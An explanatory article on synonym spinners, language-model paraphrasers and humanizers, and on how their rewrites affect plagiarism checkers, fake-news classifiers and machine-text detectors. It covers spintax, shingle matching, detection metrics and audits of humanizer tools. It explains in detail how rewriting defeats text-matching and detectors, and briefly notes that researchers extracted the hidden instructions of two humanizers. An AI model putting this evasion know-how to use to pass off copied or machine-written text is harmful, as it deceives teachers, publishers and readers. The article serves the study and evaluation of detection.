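# Article spinners and paraphrasing tools against fake-news and machine-text detectors

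## Rewriting tools, the systems they are meant to evade, and how detection is measured

Article spinning is the automatic rewriting of a text to change its wording while roughly keeping its meaning. A classic spinner replaces words and phrases with synonyms from a stored list, so "the council approved the budget" might become "the board passed the spending plan". Newer tools use a language model, the kind of software behind chatbots, which can rewrite whole sentences. People mostly use these tools to get text past automatic checks, which differ a good deal. A rewrite can get past a plagiarism checker without changing a fake-news filter's verdict. Any claim that rewriting "beats detection" therefore has to specify the kind of detection and how it was measured.

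### From search spam to humanizers

Spinning began as a way to fool search engines. They rank a page partly by the links that point to it, so someone promoting a website can post articles on many other sites with links back to it. A search engine can easily spot hundreds of copies of one article and discount them. Some early spammers avoided this by assembling pages from ready-made parts. *Detecting Phrase-Level Duplication on the World Wide Web* describes spam pages, served from a handful of machines in Germany, that a program had built from a large stock of grammatical German sentences. A spinning program needs only one article, which it rewords into as many versions as the spammer has places to post. Spinning was also cheap. In *DSpin*, Zhang, Wang and Voelker (2014) found freelance jobs paying $2 to $8 an hour for spinning by hand, while an automatic service offered to spin and post 500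 articles for $5.

Plagiarism Today's *A Brief History of Article Spinning* dates the first widely known spinner, ArticleBot, to 2004 and the peak of spinning to between mid-2005 and the end of 2010. In February 2011 Google released Panda, a change to its ranking formula that pushed down low-quality pages and affected 12% of search results. The history treats spinning as obsolete for search purposes from then on. This probably overstates the change, since Zhang and colleagues still described spinning as a popular form of web spam three years later.

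Students also began using spinners, running copied essays through free online versions to get them past Turnitin, a company that sells plagiarism checking to schools and universities. (The Plagiarism Today history discloses its writer's paid work for Turnitin.) The results could be poor. In one essay on Orwell's *1984*, "Big Brother is watching you" became "Enormous Sibling is viewing you".

Once students could have a chatbot write their essays, they also had machine authorship to hide. They could use a paraphraser, a language model that rewrites whole sentences or passages while keeping their meaning, or a humanizer, a commercial paraphraser sold to make machine-written text pass as human-written. Plagiarism Today's *Turnitin Launches Anti-AI Humanizer Feature* (2025) says Turnitin launched a detector for AI writing in February 2023, one for AI paraphrasing in July 2024 and one for humanizers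 in August 2025. Turnitin still used the older term "text spinner" when it announced the 2024 feature, which it described as marking where such a tool had probably reworked AI writing.

### Copied, false or machine-written

Text-matching software, the technology inside a plagiarism checker, checks for copying by comparing a document with a store of known ones. It usually cuts each text into shingles, which are overlapping runs of consecutive words, often four words long. "The council voted on Monday" yields "the council voted on" and "council voted on Monday". Two documents that share many shingles probably have a common source. Replacing one word changes every shingle that contains it, and spinners exploit this weakness. When the software does find a match, it can identify the source, so a person can compare the two texts.

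A fake-news classifier is a model that labels an article or claim as real or fake. The classifiers relevant here work from the text alone, without looking anything up. A machine-text detector estimates whether a model wrote a text. It may be a trained model or a statistic computed from how predictable the words are. Both tools give the user only a label or a score, with no source document to check.

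The three answers can differ, as an invented example shows. The council of a town called Westerby votes on a Monday to close the Tarn Street bridge for eleven weeks of repairs, and five articles about the bridge appear.

| Article | Copied? | False? | Written by a model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A local reporter's account of the vote | No | No | No |
| A blogger's made-up tale that inspectors hid signs of imminent collapse | No | Yes | No |
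| A language model's accurate summary of the council minutes | No | No | Yes |
| The reporter's account, put through a synonym spinner by a spam site | Yes | No | No |
| The reporter's account, reworded by a paraphraser | Yes | No | Depends on the definition |

A website that used a machine-text detector to screen out fake news would remove an accurate machine-written summary and publish a lie written by a person. In *Adapting Fake News Detection to the Era of Large Language Models*, Su, Cardie and Nakov (2023) complain that much research on machine-generated news likewise counted every machine-written article as fake, whatever its content. They instead sort news into four classes: human-written real, human-written fake, machine-written real and machine-written fake.

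Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *The Limitations of Stylometry for Detecting Machine-Generated Fake News*, found that a text's style reveals little about whether it is true. They had a language model add a one-sentence answer to a question about a CNN story, and people marked each answer true or false. A classifier could detect with high accuracy that an article contained a machine-written sentence, but when trained to separate the true additions from the false ones, it was right 71% of the time. In another test, they inserted and deleted negations in New York Times articles, and the classifier's accuracy was 53% with two such changes per article. Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Can Humans Tell?*, asked 1,054 people to rate news texts separately on "human or machine" and "legitimate or fake", and found that the participants could not reliably tell whether a person or a machine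 had written a text.

If a rewrite preserves meaning, a copied article is still copied and a false one is still false, so a checker that changes its verdict has made a mistake. Authorship, the last row of the table, is harder to judge because the rewrite may change the right answer. Perrone and Romano (2026), in *ARB*, distinguish the source of an article's content from the source of its final wording, so a machine-paraphrased human article has human content and machine wording. Whether a detector should flag it is a policy decision. *'Your AI Text is not Mine'* (2026) argues more generally that developers should build and judge a detector for a stated use, because a test for any AI involvement and a test for mostly AI-written words will label the same document differently.

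### What a classifier learns from its examples

Most fake-news classifiers, and many machine-text detectors, are trained on labelled examples. A developer collects thousands of articles marked real and thousands marked fake, and a training program adjusts the classifier's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels as often as possible. In the simplest kind of classifier, each word has one weight, which pushes the total towards "fake" or "real", and the total determines the result. The developer then tests the classifier on articles held back from training. The classifier can learn any pattern that separates the two groups, even one unrelated to whether the articles are true.

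Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, examined a popular collection of real and fake news articles used to train detectors. Its 21,417 real articles all came from one newswire, Reuters, and its 23,481 fake ones came from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged. Simple classifiers that assign weights to words score about 0.99 out of 1 on it. The agency's name occurs in 99.2% of the real articles and 0.04% of the fake ones, but removing the name and the duplicate articles only lowered one classifier's score from 0.9935 to 0.9814. Other signs of house style remained, such as "said" and the names of weekdays in the real articles, and "video" and "featured image" in the fake ones. Even after Verma deleted the thousand most predictive words, the score was 0.926.

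Verma then tried classifiers trained on this collection on LIAR, a set of political statements checked by the fact-checking site PolitiFact. Given one fake and one real statement, they scored the fake one higher only 54 to 57% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. This was a hard test because LIAR's statements average 18 words and the news articles 415, but the result fits a wider pattern. In *Evaluating Generalizability of Fine-Tuned Models for Fake News Detection*, Suprem and Pu (2022) found across nine fake-news datasets that existing models often overfitted their training data and did poorly on unseen data.

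Fake-news classifiers can also use authorship as a shortcut. Su and colleagues trained a classifier on real news that was half human-written and half machine-paraphrased. When all the fake examples in training were human-written, it caught 79.93% of human-written fakes but only 20.44% of machine-written ones. It caught only 26.19% of human-written fakes when the training fakes were all machine-written. The classifier had apparently learned to treat one kind of author as a sign of fake news. A mismatch between training and test data does not always hurt performance this much. A classifier trained only on human-written news, both real and fake, did almost as well on machine-written news.

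Machine-text detectors also do worse on unfamiliar material. Dugan, Hwang and colleagues (2024) used *RAID*, a benchmark of more than six million texts, to test a detector trained only on the output of GPT-2, an early language model. The detector caught over 95% of GPT-2's text in five kinds of writing, but rarely more than 60% of text from other models.

Rewriting an article with a spinner or paraphraser deliberately makes its word frequencies and sentence patterns differ from those in a classifier's training examples. If the classifier relies on those patterns, its label may change even though the facts in the article have not.

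### Hits, misses and false alarms

A detector typically produces a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a text counts as machine-written. The usual measures, stated here for machine-text detection, apply equally to fake news with "fake" in place of "machine-written":

- Accuracy is the share of all texts that the detector labels correctly.
- Precision is the share of flagged texts that really are machine-written.
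- Recall, or the detection rate, is the share of machine-written texts that the detector flags.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). It is low if either of them is low.
- The false-positive rate is the share of human-written texts that the detector wrongly flags.
- Detection rate at a fixed false-positive rate is recall after the tester has set the threshold so that the detector flags, say, 1% of human texts.
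- AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen machine text scores higher than a randomly chosen human one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

Papers do not always use these words in the same way. The "accuracy" that Dugan and colleagues report is the detection rate on machine-written text at a 5% false-positive rate. They fix the false-positive rate because a detector can reach almost any detection rate if its user accepts enough false positives. ZeroGPT, a commercial detector in their test, had a false-positive rate of at least 16.9% at every threshold they tried.

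Suppose a publisher screens 10,000 human articles and 1,000 machine-written ones using a detector with a 1% false-positive rate. The detector catches 90% of the machine-written articles at first, but only 30% after someone rewrites them.

| | Before rewriting | After rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Machine articles flagged | 900 | 300 |
| Machine articles missed | 100 | 700 |
| Human articles wrongly flagged | 100 | 100 |
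| Human articles passed | 9,900 | 9,900 |
| Accuracy | 98.2% | 92.7% |
| Precision | 90% | 75% |
| Recall | 90% | 30% |
| F1 | 0.90 | 0.43 |

The detector now misses seven machine articles in ten, but accuracy drops by only five and a half points because the 10,000 human articles make up most of the total. A detector that never flagged anything would score 90.9%. If the publisher had screened 1,000 articles of each kind, the same rewriting would have cut accuracy from 94.5% to 64.5%. With the original mix, precision also falls. The share of flags that are false rises from one in ten to one in four, even though the human articles have not changed.

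AUROC is the area under the curve that plots detection rate against false-positive rate at every possible threshold. It would be the same for either mix of articles, because it compares one machine text with one human text at a time. AUROC can't be calculated from the table, because it depends on every score, not just on which side of one threshold each score fell. The part of the plot below a 1% false-positive rate covers one hundredth of the width, so it can contribute at most 0.01 to the area. A detector can therefore lose most of its detections at those low false-positive rates with little change in its AUROC.

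Perrone and Romano tested Fast-DetectGPT, a detector that uses the probabilities a language model assigns to words. At a 1% false-positive rate, it caught 91.2% of text that models had written from scratch, but only 30.8% of human-written text that the same models had reworded. The AUROC was 0.990 for the first kind of text and still 0.874 for the second. The test compared two kinds of machine-worded text, not the same articles before and after rewording. *A Practical Examination of AI-Generated Text Detectors for Large Language Models* (2024) reports a detector with an AUROC of 0.89 that caught under 20% at the same false-positive rate.

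AUROC and detection at a fixed false-positive rate can move in opposite directions. In *Attacking Only Half the Data*, Shill and Nandi (2026) ran machine-written text through a paraphraser once and scored it against untouched human writing. AUROC rose for five of nine detectors, while detection at a 1% false-positive rate fell for all nine. For Binoculars, AUROC rose from 0.854 to 0.935 while detection fell from 74% to 68%. Shill and Nandi explain that paraphrasing makes the scores of machine texts more uniform. Fewer machine texts then score as clearly human, which raises AUROC, but fewer also have scores extreme enough to pass a strict threshold.

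Accuracy and F1 can also fall because the threshold no longer suits the texts. In *Is Your Paper Being Reviewed by an LLM?* (2025), thresholds set to flag 1% of human-written peer reviews at one conference flagged 10.6% at another with GLTR and 0.9% with Binoculars. Verma saw F1 drop from 0.9905 to 0.8067 when the test articles covered different topics from the training articles, while AUROC stayed high. Fake articles made up 46% of the original test set and 12% of the new one, and restoring the original mix raised F1 to 0.9427. Most of the drop therefore came from the changed mix and a threshold that no longer fitted, and a smaller part came from the detector becoming worse at telling fake articles from real ones. A better threshold can recover some of the loss when the detector still ranks texts well, but choosing one requires labelled examples of the new material, which the operator of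 a working filter often does not have.

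## How a synonym-swapping spinner works

A classic spinner swaps some of the words and phrases in a sentence and leaves the rest mostly unchanged. It needs only a list of synonyms and a way of choosing from it, so a reader can work through every step by hand.

### The synonym dictionary

A synonym-swapping spinner takes its replacements from a synonym dictionary, a file that pairs each replaceable word or phrase with its alternatives. Zhang and colleagues examined the dictionary used by The Best Spinner, which cost $77 a year and was treated as the standard tool on spammers' forums. The program downloaded an encrypted copy of the dictionary every time it started, and the researchers reverse-engineered the program to read it. In August 2013 the dictionary held 750,114 synonyms in 92,386 lines, about eight to a line, and each line began with the word or phrase to replace.

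People compiled this dictionary by hand, and it changed slowly. When Zhang and colleagues compared two copies downloaded 138 days apart, 94% of the words were the same. *Detection of tortured phrases in scientific literature* (2024) suggests this stability could explain why the same odd substitutions recur in spun text, though the figure comes from one program over a short period.

Each line in the synonym list is independent of the others. The line for "bridge" might list "crossing", and the line for "crossing" might list "junction", even if "junction" is not listed under "bridge". Spinning a text twice can therefore introduce words that no single lookup would have produced and that are further from the original meaning.

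### From a sentence to spintax

Take a 20-word sentence from the invented report about the bridge in Westerby:

> The council voted on Monday to close the Tarn Street bridge for eleven weeks while workers repair its damaged arches.

The spinner goes through the sentence and looks up its words and phrases in the dictionary. Suppose it finds entries for five words and takes three synonyms for each. It then writes the sentence out in spintax, a notation in which curly braces enclose a slot and vertical bars separate the options for that slot:

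> The council {voted|decided|agreed|opted} on Monday to {close|shut|seal|near} the Tarn Street {bridge|crossing|span|viaduct} for eleven weeks {while|as|whilst|though} workers repair its {damaged|broken|cracked|hurt} arches.

To produce a finished version, the spinner picks one option for each slot and deletes the braces. Taking the second option every time gives:

> The council decided on Monday to shut the Tarn Street crossing for eleven weeks as workers repair its broken arches.

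Three of the options are plainly wrong ("near", "though" and "hurt"), and a spinner that picks at random is as likely to use them as the others.

The Best Spinner let its user choose how often it tried to replace a word, how many synonyms it used and whether the original word stayed among the options. The user could also edit the spintax by hand before generating any text. Spintax can be nested, meaning that an option can contain another slot. In "{approved|{waved|signed} through}", for example, the second option is a choice between "waved through" and "signed through".

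Other spinners use the same notation. NiteoW's *Python bindings for SpinRewriter API*, the documentation for a connector to a rival service, shows the output for "This is the text we want to spin." One slot contains "This is", "This really is", "That is" and "This can be", and another has four ways of saying "want to". Even in this showcase example, the substitutions can change the meaning, since "this can be" is a weaker statement than "this is".

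### How many versions one article yields

The number of possible versions is the product of the number of options in each slot. The Westerby sentence has five slots with four options each, so it yields 4^5 = 1,024 versions. Ten such slots yield 4^10 = 1,048,576, including the original text. If the user removes the original words from the options, three remain in each slot and the total falls to 3^10 = 59,049. With nested spintax, the options within each slot are added before the slot totals are multiplied, so the "approved" example counts as three options.

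These totals exaggerate the variety. A spammer who posts many versions needs them to differ from one another as well as from the source. With four options per slot, at most four of the million versions can differ from one another in every slot, because a fifth would have to repeat a word in each. Two versions picked at random will match in two or three of the ten slots on average, and have only about a 6% chance of differing in all ten. They also share every word outside the slots. Zhang and colleagues used such shared words, the ones missing from the dictionary, to trace spun articles to a common source.

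### Why shingle matching fails

A four-word shingle stays the same only if all four of its words do. The Westerby sentence has 20 words, so it has 17 overlapping four-word shingles, one starting at each of the first 17 words. Replacing "close" with "shut" changes four of them: "on Monday to close", "Monday to close the", "to close the Tarn" and "close the Tarn Street". Replacing "Council", the second word, would change only two, because words near either end of the sentence belong to fewer shingles.

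A common way to score the overlap between two texts is the Jaccard coefficient, which divides the number of shingles the texts share by the number of different shingles in the two together:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Identical texts score 1 and texts with no shingle in common score 0. After the single swap, the two sentences share 13 of their 21 distinct shingles, so changing one word in twenty cuts the score to 0.62. Further swaps also lower the score out of proportion to the number of words changed.

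| Words swapped | Words unchanged | Shingles unchanged | Jaccard score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 17 | 1.00 |
| "close" | 19 | 13 | 0.62 |
| "voted", "close", "bridge", "damaged" | 16 | 4 | 0.13 |
| The same four and "while" | 15 | 0 | 0.00 |

In the last row, three-quarters of the words are still in place, and anyone comparing the two sentences would see that one came from the other, but they share no four-word run. This is because the five swapped words are exactly four places apart, so every run of four words contains one of them. Five is also the minimum for this sentence, since four swaps can destroy at most 16 of its 17 shingles.

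A checker could use shorter shingles. Four three-word shingles survive all five swaps: "on Monday to", "the Tarn Street", "for eleven weeks" and "workers repair its". "The Tarn Street" is a useful clue, but countless unrelated articles contain "on Monday to" or "for eleven weeks", and a checker that counted such matches would wrongly flag many innocent writers. According to Zhang and colleagues, the manual and tutorial videos for The Best Spinner recommended changing at least one word in four because popular duplicate checkers could not use shingles of three words or fewer without too many false positives.

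### What The Best Spinner did to a real article

Real spinning is less regular than the worked example. Zhang and colleagues took a 482-word article on mobile advertising from an online article directory and used The Best Spinner to produce five versions at each of 16 combinations of settings. They measured the share of each version's words that also appeared in the original, and used four-word shingles to measure the similarity between articles spun from the same source. They took the same measurements on five unrelated articles for comparison. The table gives the results with the synonym limit set to three and the original word still among the options.

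| How often the spinner tried to swap | Words shared | Shingle similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Every fourth word | 84% | 50.1% |
| Every third word | 79% | 47.5% |
| Every second word | 70% | 30.5% |
| Every word | 49% | 23.2% |
| Unrelated articles | 26% | 20.1% |

The program left 84% of the words unchanged, although changing one word in four would have left 75%. Part of the difference arose because the spinner sometimes drew the original word again. Removing the original words from the options lowered the share to 78%. Words with no dictionary entry probably account for some of the rest. Each missed swap leaves a longer stretch of untouched text, which helps to explain why shingle similarity stayed above zero at this setting but fell to zero in the Westerby sentence.

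Across all 16 combinations, the share of words in common with the original article ranged from 35% to 84%. It was lowest when the spinner tried to replace every word and never kept the original word. Unrelated articles had 26% of words in common, because all English articles use words like "the" and "of". By this measure, the most heavily spun versions were only nine points closer to their source than a random article was.

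Shingle similarity ranged from 60.7% down to 21.1%, so at the heaviest settings a shingle checker could barely distinguish two versions of one article from two articles on different subjects. The highest figure unexpectedly came from a setting that removed the original words, possibly because with fewer words to choose from, two versions are more likely to receive the same synonym.

The 20.1% for unrelated articles is surprisingly high, because two articles on different subjects should share almost no four-word runs. The average may have included each article's perfect match with itself, which would keep it from falling below 20% in a group of five. If so, the 21.1% corresponds to a true similarity of about 1%, and the 60.7% to about 51%. Correcting for this would strengthen the case against shingle matching, at least for heavy spinning.

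### SpinBot and SpinnerChief

The Best Spinner is the only spinner in this section whose dictionary researchers have read. The section also covers two others because researchers have used them to produce test material, but outsiders know much less about how those two work.

SpinBot is a website that rewrites text entered in a box. Cabanac, Labbé and Magazinov (2021), in *Tortured phrases*, found archived copies of it going back to January 2011. It rewrote up to 10,000 characters at a time for free, and a subscription at $10 a month or $75 a year removed the advertisements and the tests to prove visitors were human. Software developers could buy credits to use SpinBot from their own programs, at prices from $5 for 1,000 credits to $2,000 for 500,000. Several other rewriting sites advertised that they ran on SpinBot, so people who try several free spinners may be using the same one. According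 to Techjockey's software directory listing, *SpinBot Software Pricing, Features & Reviews*, the limit is still 10,000 characters, and users do not have to write spintax or manage synonyms themselves.

SpinBot's owners published neither its code nor any account of its technology, so researchers have to infer its method from its output. Cabanac and colleagues repeatedly submitted the proverb that the road to hell is paved with good intentions. One run returned it unchanged, while others returned "The way to damnation is cleared with sincere goals" and "The way to hellfire is cleared with honest goals". The sentence structure never changed, and the replacement words came from a small set, as they would if SpinBot drew them from a stored list. The researchers also submitted standard technical terms and got back the same strange versions they had found in published papers. These results fit a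 synonym dictionary well, but they don't rule out a more elaborate method.

*SGG* (2020) built SpinBot into a fake-news detector. The method spins an article and compares features of the two versions. It is based on the assumptions that SpinBot makes text look scholarly and that people who spread fake news do not write that way. Phrases like "the way to hellfire" make the first assumption hard to accept.

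SpinnerChief gives its users more control. In *Identifying Machine-Paraphrased Plagiarism*, Wahle, Ruas and colleagues (2022) used it and SpinBot to rewrite research papers, student theses and Wikipedia articles. They ran SpinnerChief at its default setting, which targets every fourth word, and at a heavier one, which targets every second word. It changed 12.58% of words at the default setting and 19.37% at the heavier one. As with The Best Spinner, the setting is only a target, and the actual change was about half as large or less. SpinBot, which offered no such setting in this study, changed roughly as many words as SpinnerChief did at the heavier setting.

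Wahle and colleagues say that the methods of both tools are unknown and that SpinnerChief might use different methods at its two settings. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026) reprints the study four years later and repeats the statement.

Most public information about SpinnerChief comes from its vendor through software directories and is best read as advertising. SourceForge's *Spinner Chief* describes version 6, sold for a one-time payment of $88, which could correct "a apple" to "an apple" and reorder the items in a list. GetApp's *SpinnerChief Reviews, Prices & Ratings* lists the company as based in the United Arab Emirates and founded in 2011. It also lists a Windows desktop program, a web version, a synonym database, nested spintax, support for more than 20 languages and batch processing of thousands of articles. Software Finder gives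 prices from $99 a year to $547 for a lifetime licence, with custom prices for large customers.

The cheapest of those plans is now called "AI Humanizer", and according to GetApp's listing, the desktop version runs AI models on the user's own computer. The name SpinnerChief therefore covers a classic spinner and, more recently, something closer to a paraphraser. Test results for "SpinnerChief" apply to the version and setting that the researchers used, and may be a poor guide to what a customer gets today.

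### Wrong senses and broken phrases

A dictionary lookup starts from a spelling, and one spelling can have several meanings. Wahle and colleagues print a sample sentence about quantum physics in which SpinBot changed "operator algebras" to "administrator algebras". "Administrator" is a fair synonym when an operator is a person who runs something, but in mathematics an operator is a kind of function. In the same sentence, SpinBot changed "quantum field theory" to "quantum field hypothesis" and "algebraic" to "arithmetical", which would also be defensible in other sentences.

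A human reader works out which sense of a word is meant from the words around it, which a simple lookup doesn't use. This is how the three bad options got into the Westerby spintax. "Near" is a synonym for the adjective "close", "though" for "while" in the sense of "although", and "hurt" for "damaged" when the damage is to a person. Only three of the twenty options are wrong, but each is in a different slot, so only 4 × 3 × 4 × 3 × 3 = 432 of the 1,024 versions avoid all three. The other 592 contain at least one mistake. A full article has many more slots, so an unedited version without a mistake would be rare.

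Set phrases cause a related problem because their meaning belongs to the whole phrase, not the separate words. SpinBot gave Cabanac and colleagues "enormous data" for "big data", and both "counterfeit consciousness" and "man-made brainpower" for "artificial intelligence". They call such results "tortured phrases" and found some in published papers, including "arbitrary get right of passage to" for "random access", which also treats the noun "access" as a verb. A spinner whose dictionary includes whole phrases, as The Best Spinner's did, can match "random access" as a unit and replace it sensibly or leave it alone. But someone has to add each phrase first, and specialist fields have thousands of them.

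Swapping words one at a time also damages grammar. In one SpinnerChief sample, "songs" became "music" while the verb stayed plural, giving "All of the music were recorded". Zhang and colleagues tried to match spun articles by grammar instead of vocabulary. They labelled every word as a noun, verb and so on, expecting a synonym to have the same label as the word it replaced. The similarity was only 20.8 to 38.8%, against 20.1% for unrelated articles. The comparison treated each sentence's sequence of labels as one unit, so replacing a single word with a two-word phrase was enough to spoil the match for a whole sentence. The low scores therefore don't mean that most swaps changed a noun into a verb.

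Some errors alter what a text claims. In the same SpinnerChief sample, "Richard Baskin" became "Rich Baskin", and songs recorded "throughout 1987" became music recorded "in 1987". *Detection of tortured phrases in scientific literature* gives a simple demonstration in which a cat "eating its food" becomes a feline "savoring its meal", and even this adds the claim that the cat enjoyed it. Researchers who spin news articles to test a fake-news classifier normally keep each article's original "real" or "fake" label, but spinning can introduce a false statement into a true article. If the classifier's output then changes, the change may be justified.

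A patient user can prevent most of these errors. Deleting "near", "though" and "hurt" from the Westerby spintax takes a few seconds and leaves 432 versions, all readable. SpinnerChief's vendor admits in the SourceForge listing that the best results still need manual work. Zhang and colleagues read a sample of spun pages from the web and found that some were awkward or made little sense, while others read smoothly enough to suggest that a person had edited them.

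## Language-model paraphrasers and humanizers, and what their rewrites lose

Unlike a synonym spinner, a language-model paraphraser takes in the whole passage and writes a new one. It makes far fewer mistakes like turning "close" into "near" where it means "shut", and its output usually reads much better. But it can change a number, a name or a quotation, and the new sentence will read so smoothly that the reader has no sign of the change.

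### Writing the passage again, token by token

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. To paraphrase, a program gives the model the original passage with a request to reword it. The program picks the first token of the rewrite from the model's probabilities, adds it to the text, runs the model again for the second token, and continues until the rewrite is finished. The probability of a whole rewrite is the product of these steps:

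P(rewrite | source) = P(w₁ | source) × P(w₂ | source, w₁) × P(w₃ | source, w₁, w₂) × …

Here w₁, w₂ and so on are the tokens of the rewrite. Every choice depends on the source and on the words already written, so a rewrite can start from a different point in the sentence and still end up grammatical. The report from Westerby said:

> The council voted on Monday to close the Tarn Street bridge for eleven weeks while workers repair its damaged arches.

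A paraphraser might return:

> Tarn Street bridge will close for eleven weeks after a council vote on Monday, so that workers can mend its damaged arches.

The new sentence starts with the bridge, turns the verb "voted" into a noun and is two words longer. Fourteen of its 22 words also appear in the original, but the two sentences share no four-word run. The paraphraser defeated the shingle test mostly by moving words around, with hardly any synonyms.

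The rewrite keeps all the facts, though the procedure doesn't guarantee this. A spinner leaves a word unchanged if its dictionary has no entry for it, but a paraphraser has to generate "eleven" again. That is usually the most likely token because it appears in the source, but "almost three months" would also fit, and choosing it would produce a fluent sentence with a less precise figure.

### The 2022 test of T5 and GPT-3

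Wahle, Ruas and colleagues (2022) published an early study of such rewrites, *How Large Language Models are Transforming Machine-Paraphrased Plagiarism*, as a follow-up to their work on SpinBot and SpinnerChief. They paraphrased research papers, student theses and Wikipedia articles with Google's T5 and OpenAI's GPT-3, two models that generate text token by token. T5 and GPT-3 are now very old, and the study is mainly useful for comparing them with earlier tools.

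The researchers tried several sizes of each model. Larger ones stayed closer to the original's meaning but also repeated more of its wording. So they generated several candidates for each text and chose one that scored high on similarity of meaning and low on shared words. For "Later in his career, Gates has pursued many business and philanthropic endeavors", they chose "Gates focused on business and charitable efforts later in his career". The rewrite drops "many", and "focused on" is a slightly stronger claim than "pursued".

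Of the study's 105 participants, 50 saw one paragraph at a time, never beside its source, and judged whether it was original or machine-paraphrased. The other 55, five of whom had published research on plagiarism detection, rated texts from 1 to 5 for clarity, fluency and coherence. The comparison included BERT and RoBERTa, older language models that fill in blanked-out words using the words on both sides. Unlike a spinner, they choose replacements that fit the context, but they keep the sentence structure.

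| Text | Readers' accuracy | Clarity | Fluency | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpinnerChief | 82% | 2.52 | 2.94 | 2.83 |
| BERT | 67% | 3.45 | 3.34 | 3.73 |
| RoBERTa | 65% | not rated | not rated | not rated |
| T5 | 56% | not rated | not rated | not rated |
| GPT-3 | 53% | 3.92 | 3.60 | 3.72 |
| Originals | – | 3.98 | 4.21 | 3.81 |

Readers could usually spot SpinnerChief's rewrites, but their accuracy on GPT-3's was close to the 50% expected from guessing. The accuracy figures exclude "I don't know" answers, which were more common for T5 and GPT-3. According to the paper's abstract, GPT-3's paraphrases were rated as high as the originals. That is about right for clarity and coherence, but GPT-3 scored 0.6 points lower on fluency, and the scores quoted in the abstract are actually those of the originals.

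The researchers had picked the best of several candidates, so someone who ran GPT-3 once would probably have got a weaker text. More fundamentally, no participant compared a paraphrase with its source, so a paragraph with the wrong date could have scored 5 for clarity, fluency and coherence.

### Humanizers as a product

Bao, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Triospect*, list 16 commercial humanizers, and the market extends beyond small anonymous websites. Scribbr's *AI Humanizer* page offers to remove "the telltale signs of AI-generated text", and the company also offers a plagiarism checker and an AI detector. According to The Star's *Student cheating is becoming impossible to detect in an AI era* (2026), big technology companies and small start-ups both use social media to promote tools for getting past teachers and detectors.

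Vendors tend to promise that detectors will take the rewritten text for human writing and that its meaning will not change. The humanizer company StealthGPT advertises "the most undetectable AI writing engine ever created" on its website, which also carries *Is Pangram AI Detector Accurate?* (Gherman, 2026), a review of a product from the rival detection industry. In the announcement, the company mentions tests of how often the text gets past detectors but gives no numbers. Claims like this are advertising, and buyers can't easily check either promise.

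The Chinese news report *“人性化”工具可消除AI生成文本的痕迹，引发科学家警惕* (李, 2026) describes a free humanizer for research papers and grant applications, whose stated principle was to remove traces of AI without changing the meaning. A science policy researcher supported it because many scientists write in a second language and use AI to polish their English. A plant biologist called it cheating. The developer later changed the tool's description from removing common signs of AI to improving "clarity and tone", and added that authors must still disclose their use of AI.

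### What an audit of 19 tools found

In *DAMAGE*, Masrour, Emi and Spero (2025) read several samples from each of 19 humanizers and paraphrasing tools and noted how each tool had changed the vocabulary, grammar and sentence structure. All three researchers worked for Pangram Labs, which sells a machine-text detector, so they had a commercial interest in the subject.

Some of the tools were language models with a short set of instructions. The researchers extracted the instructions from two of them; one asked for a conversational tone and the other for college-level writing. Other tools kept the structure of each sentence and replaced single words, apparently from a dictionary. A product sold as a "humanizer" may therefore be an old-style synonym spinner.

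Masrour and colleagues sorted the tools into three groups by the fluency and faithfulness of their output, leaving aside whether it fooled detectors. Eight tools kept the tone and vocabulary level of the original. Four made the writing worse but preserved the message. The remaining seven often produced nonsense or distorted the meaning. One inserted a reference to "(Westwood, 2013)" that was not in the source, and others added a row of question marks in brackets or the string "CGSizeMake pp 18-23". Another tool broke every sentence into single-clause statements. Even in the best group, one tool sometimes added personal pronouns, which could make a news report read like a personal account.

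Tools built on language models generally produced better writing than synonym replacers, but the auditors found them less faithful to the source. These tools reworded whole paragraphs, and some added or deleted sentences. So restructuring a passage makes a paraphraser more fluent than a spinner but also gives it more ways to change what the passage claims.

The researchers showed GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, 25 samples per tool, each paired with the text before humanizing, and asked which was more fluent and coherent. It chose the humanized version 26% of the time for the best group of tools, 14.67% for the middle group and 2.67% for the worst. If humanizing did no harm, the humanized version should win about half the time. A model acting as judge may favour ordinary machine prose over anything that departs from it, so these figures could understate the rewrites' fluency. But a journalist who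 tried the tools on her own writing came to a similar view in Tom's Guide's *I tested popular AI humanizers*, whose headline says they made it "much worse".

The audit is almost two years old, and vendors change their products often. It also judged faithfulness by impression rather than by counting changed facts.

### Counting changed numbers, names and quotations

Wang, Zhu and Chen (2026), in *Humanized but Still True?*, did make such a count. They used the October 2026 edition of a public leaderboard that runs 11 commercial humanizers on the same 33 machine-written texts, including essays, marketing copy, business emails and news articles. It publishes all 363 rewrites. (They also tested whether detectors could recognise humanized text, a separate question.)

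Their checker is a program with fixed rules. It extracts three kinds of unit from each source text and looks for them in the rewrite:

- It compares numbers and dates by value, so "$1.9 billion" and "1,900 million" match. Rounding counts as a change. So does a switch of units, even an exact one such as "two decades" to "twenty years".
- It accepts a person's or organisation's name if the surname, the full name, a standard acronym or another distinctive part of the name survives.
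- It requires any passage of three or more words in quotation marks to reappear word for word, ignoring capitals and punctuation.

The checker counts a unit as altered if it is missing or changed. It would pass a rewrite of the Westerby sentence that kept "eleven weeks" and fail one that said "almost three months".

Only 20 of the 33 sources contained any such unit. Each humanizer altered at least one unit in 7 to 13 of those 20 documents (35 to 65%).

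| What the checker looked at | Total in the sources | Altered, lowest to highest of the 11 tools |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers and dates | 56 | 2 to 13 |
| Names | 23 | 0 to 8 |
| Quoted passages | 15 | 11 to 15 |
| Documents with any of these | 20 | 7 to 13 |
| Documents with numbers or names | 19 | 2 to 11 (quotations ignored) |

The percentages are rough because there were so few documents. The 95% confidence interval is 43 to 82% for the highest rate and 18 to 57% for the lowest. The September edition, which used different texts, gave 19 to 50%.

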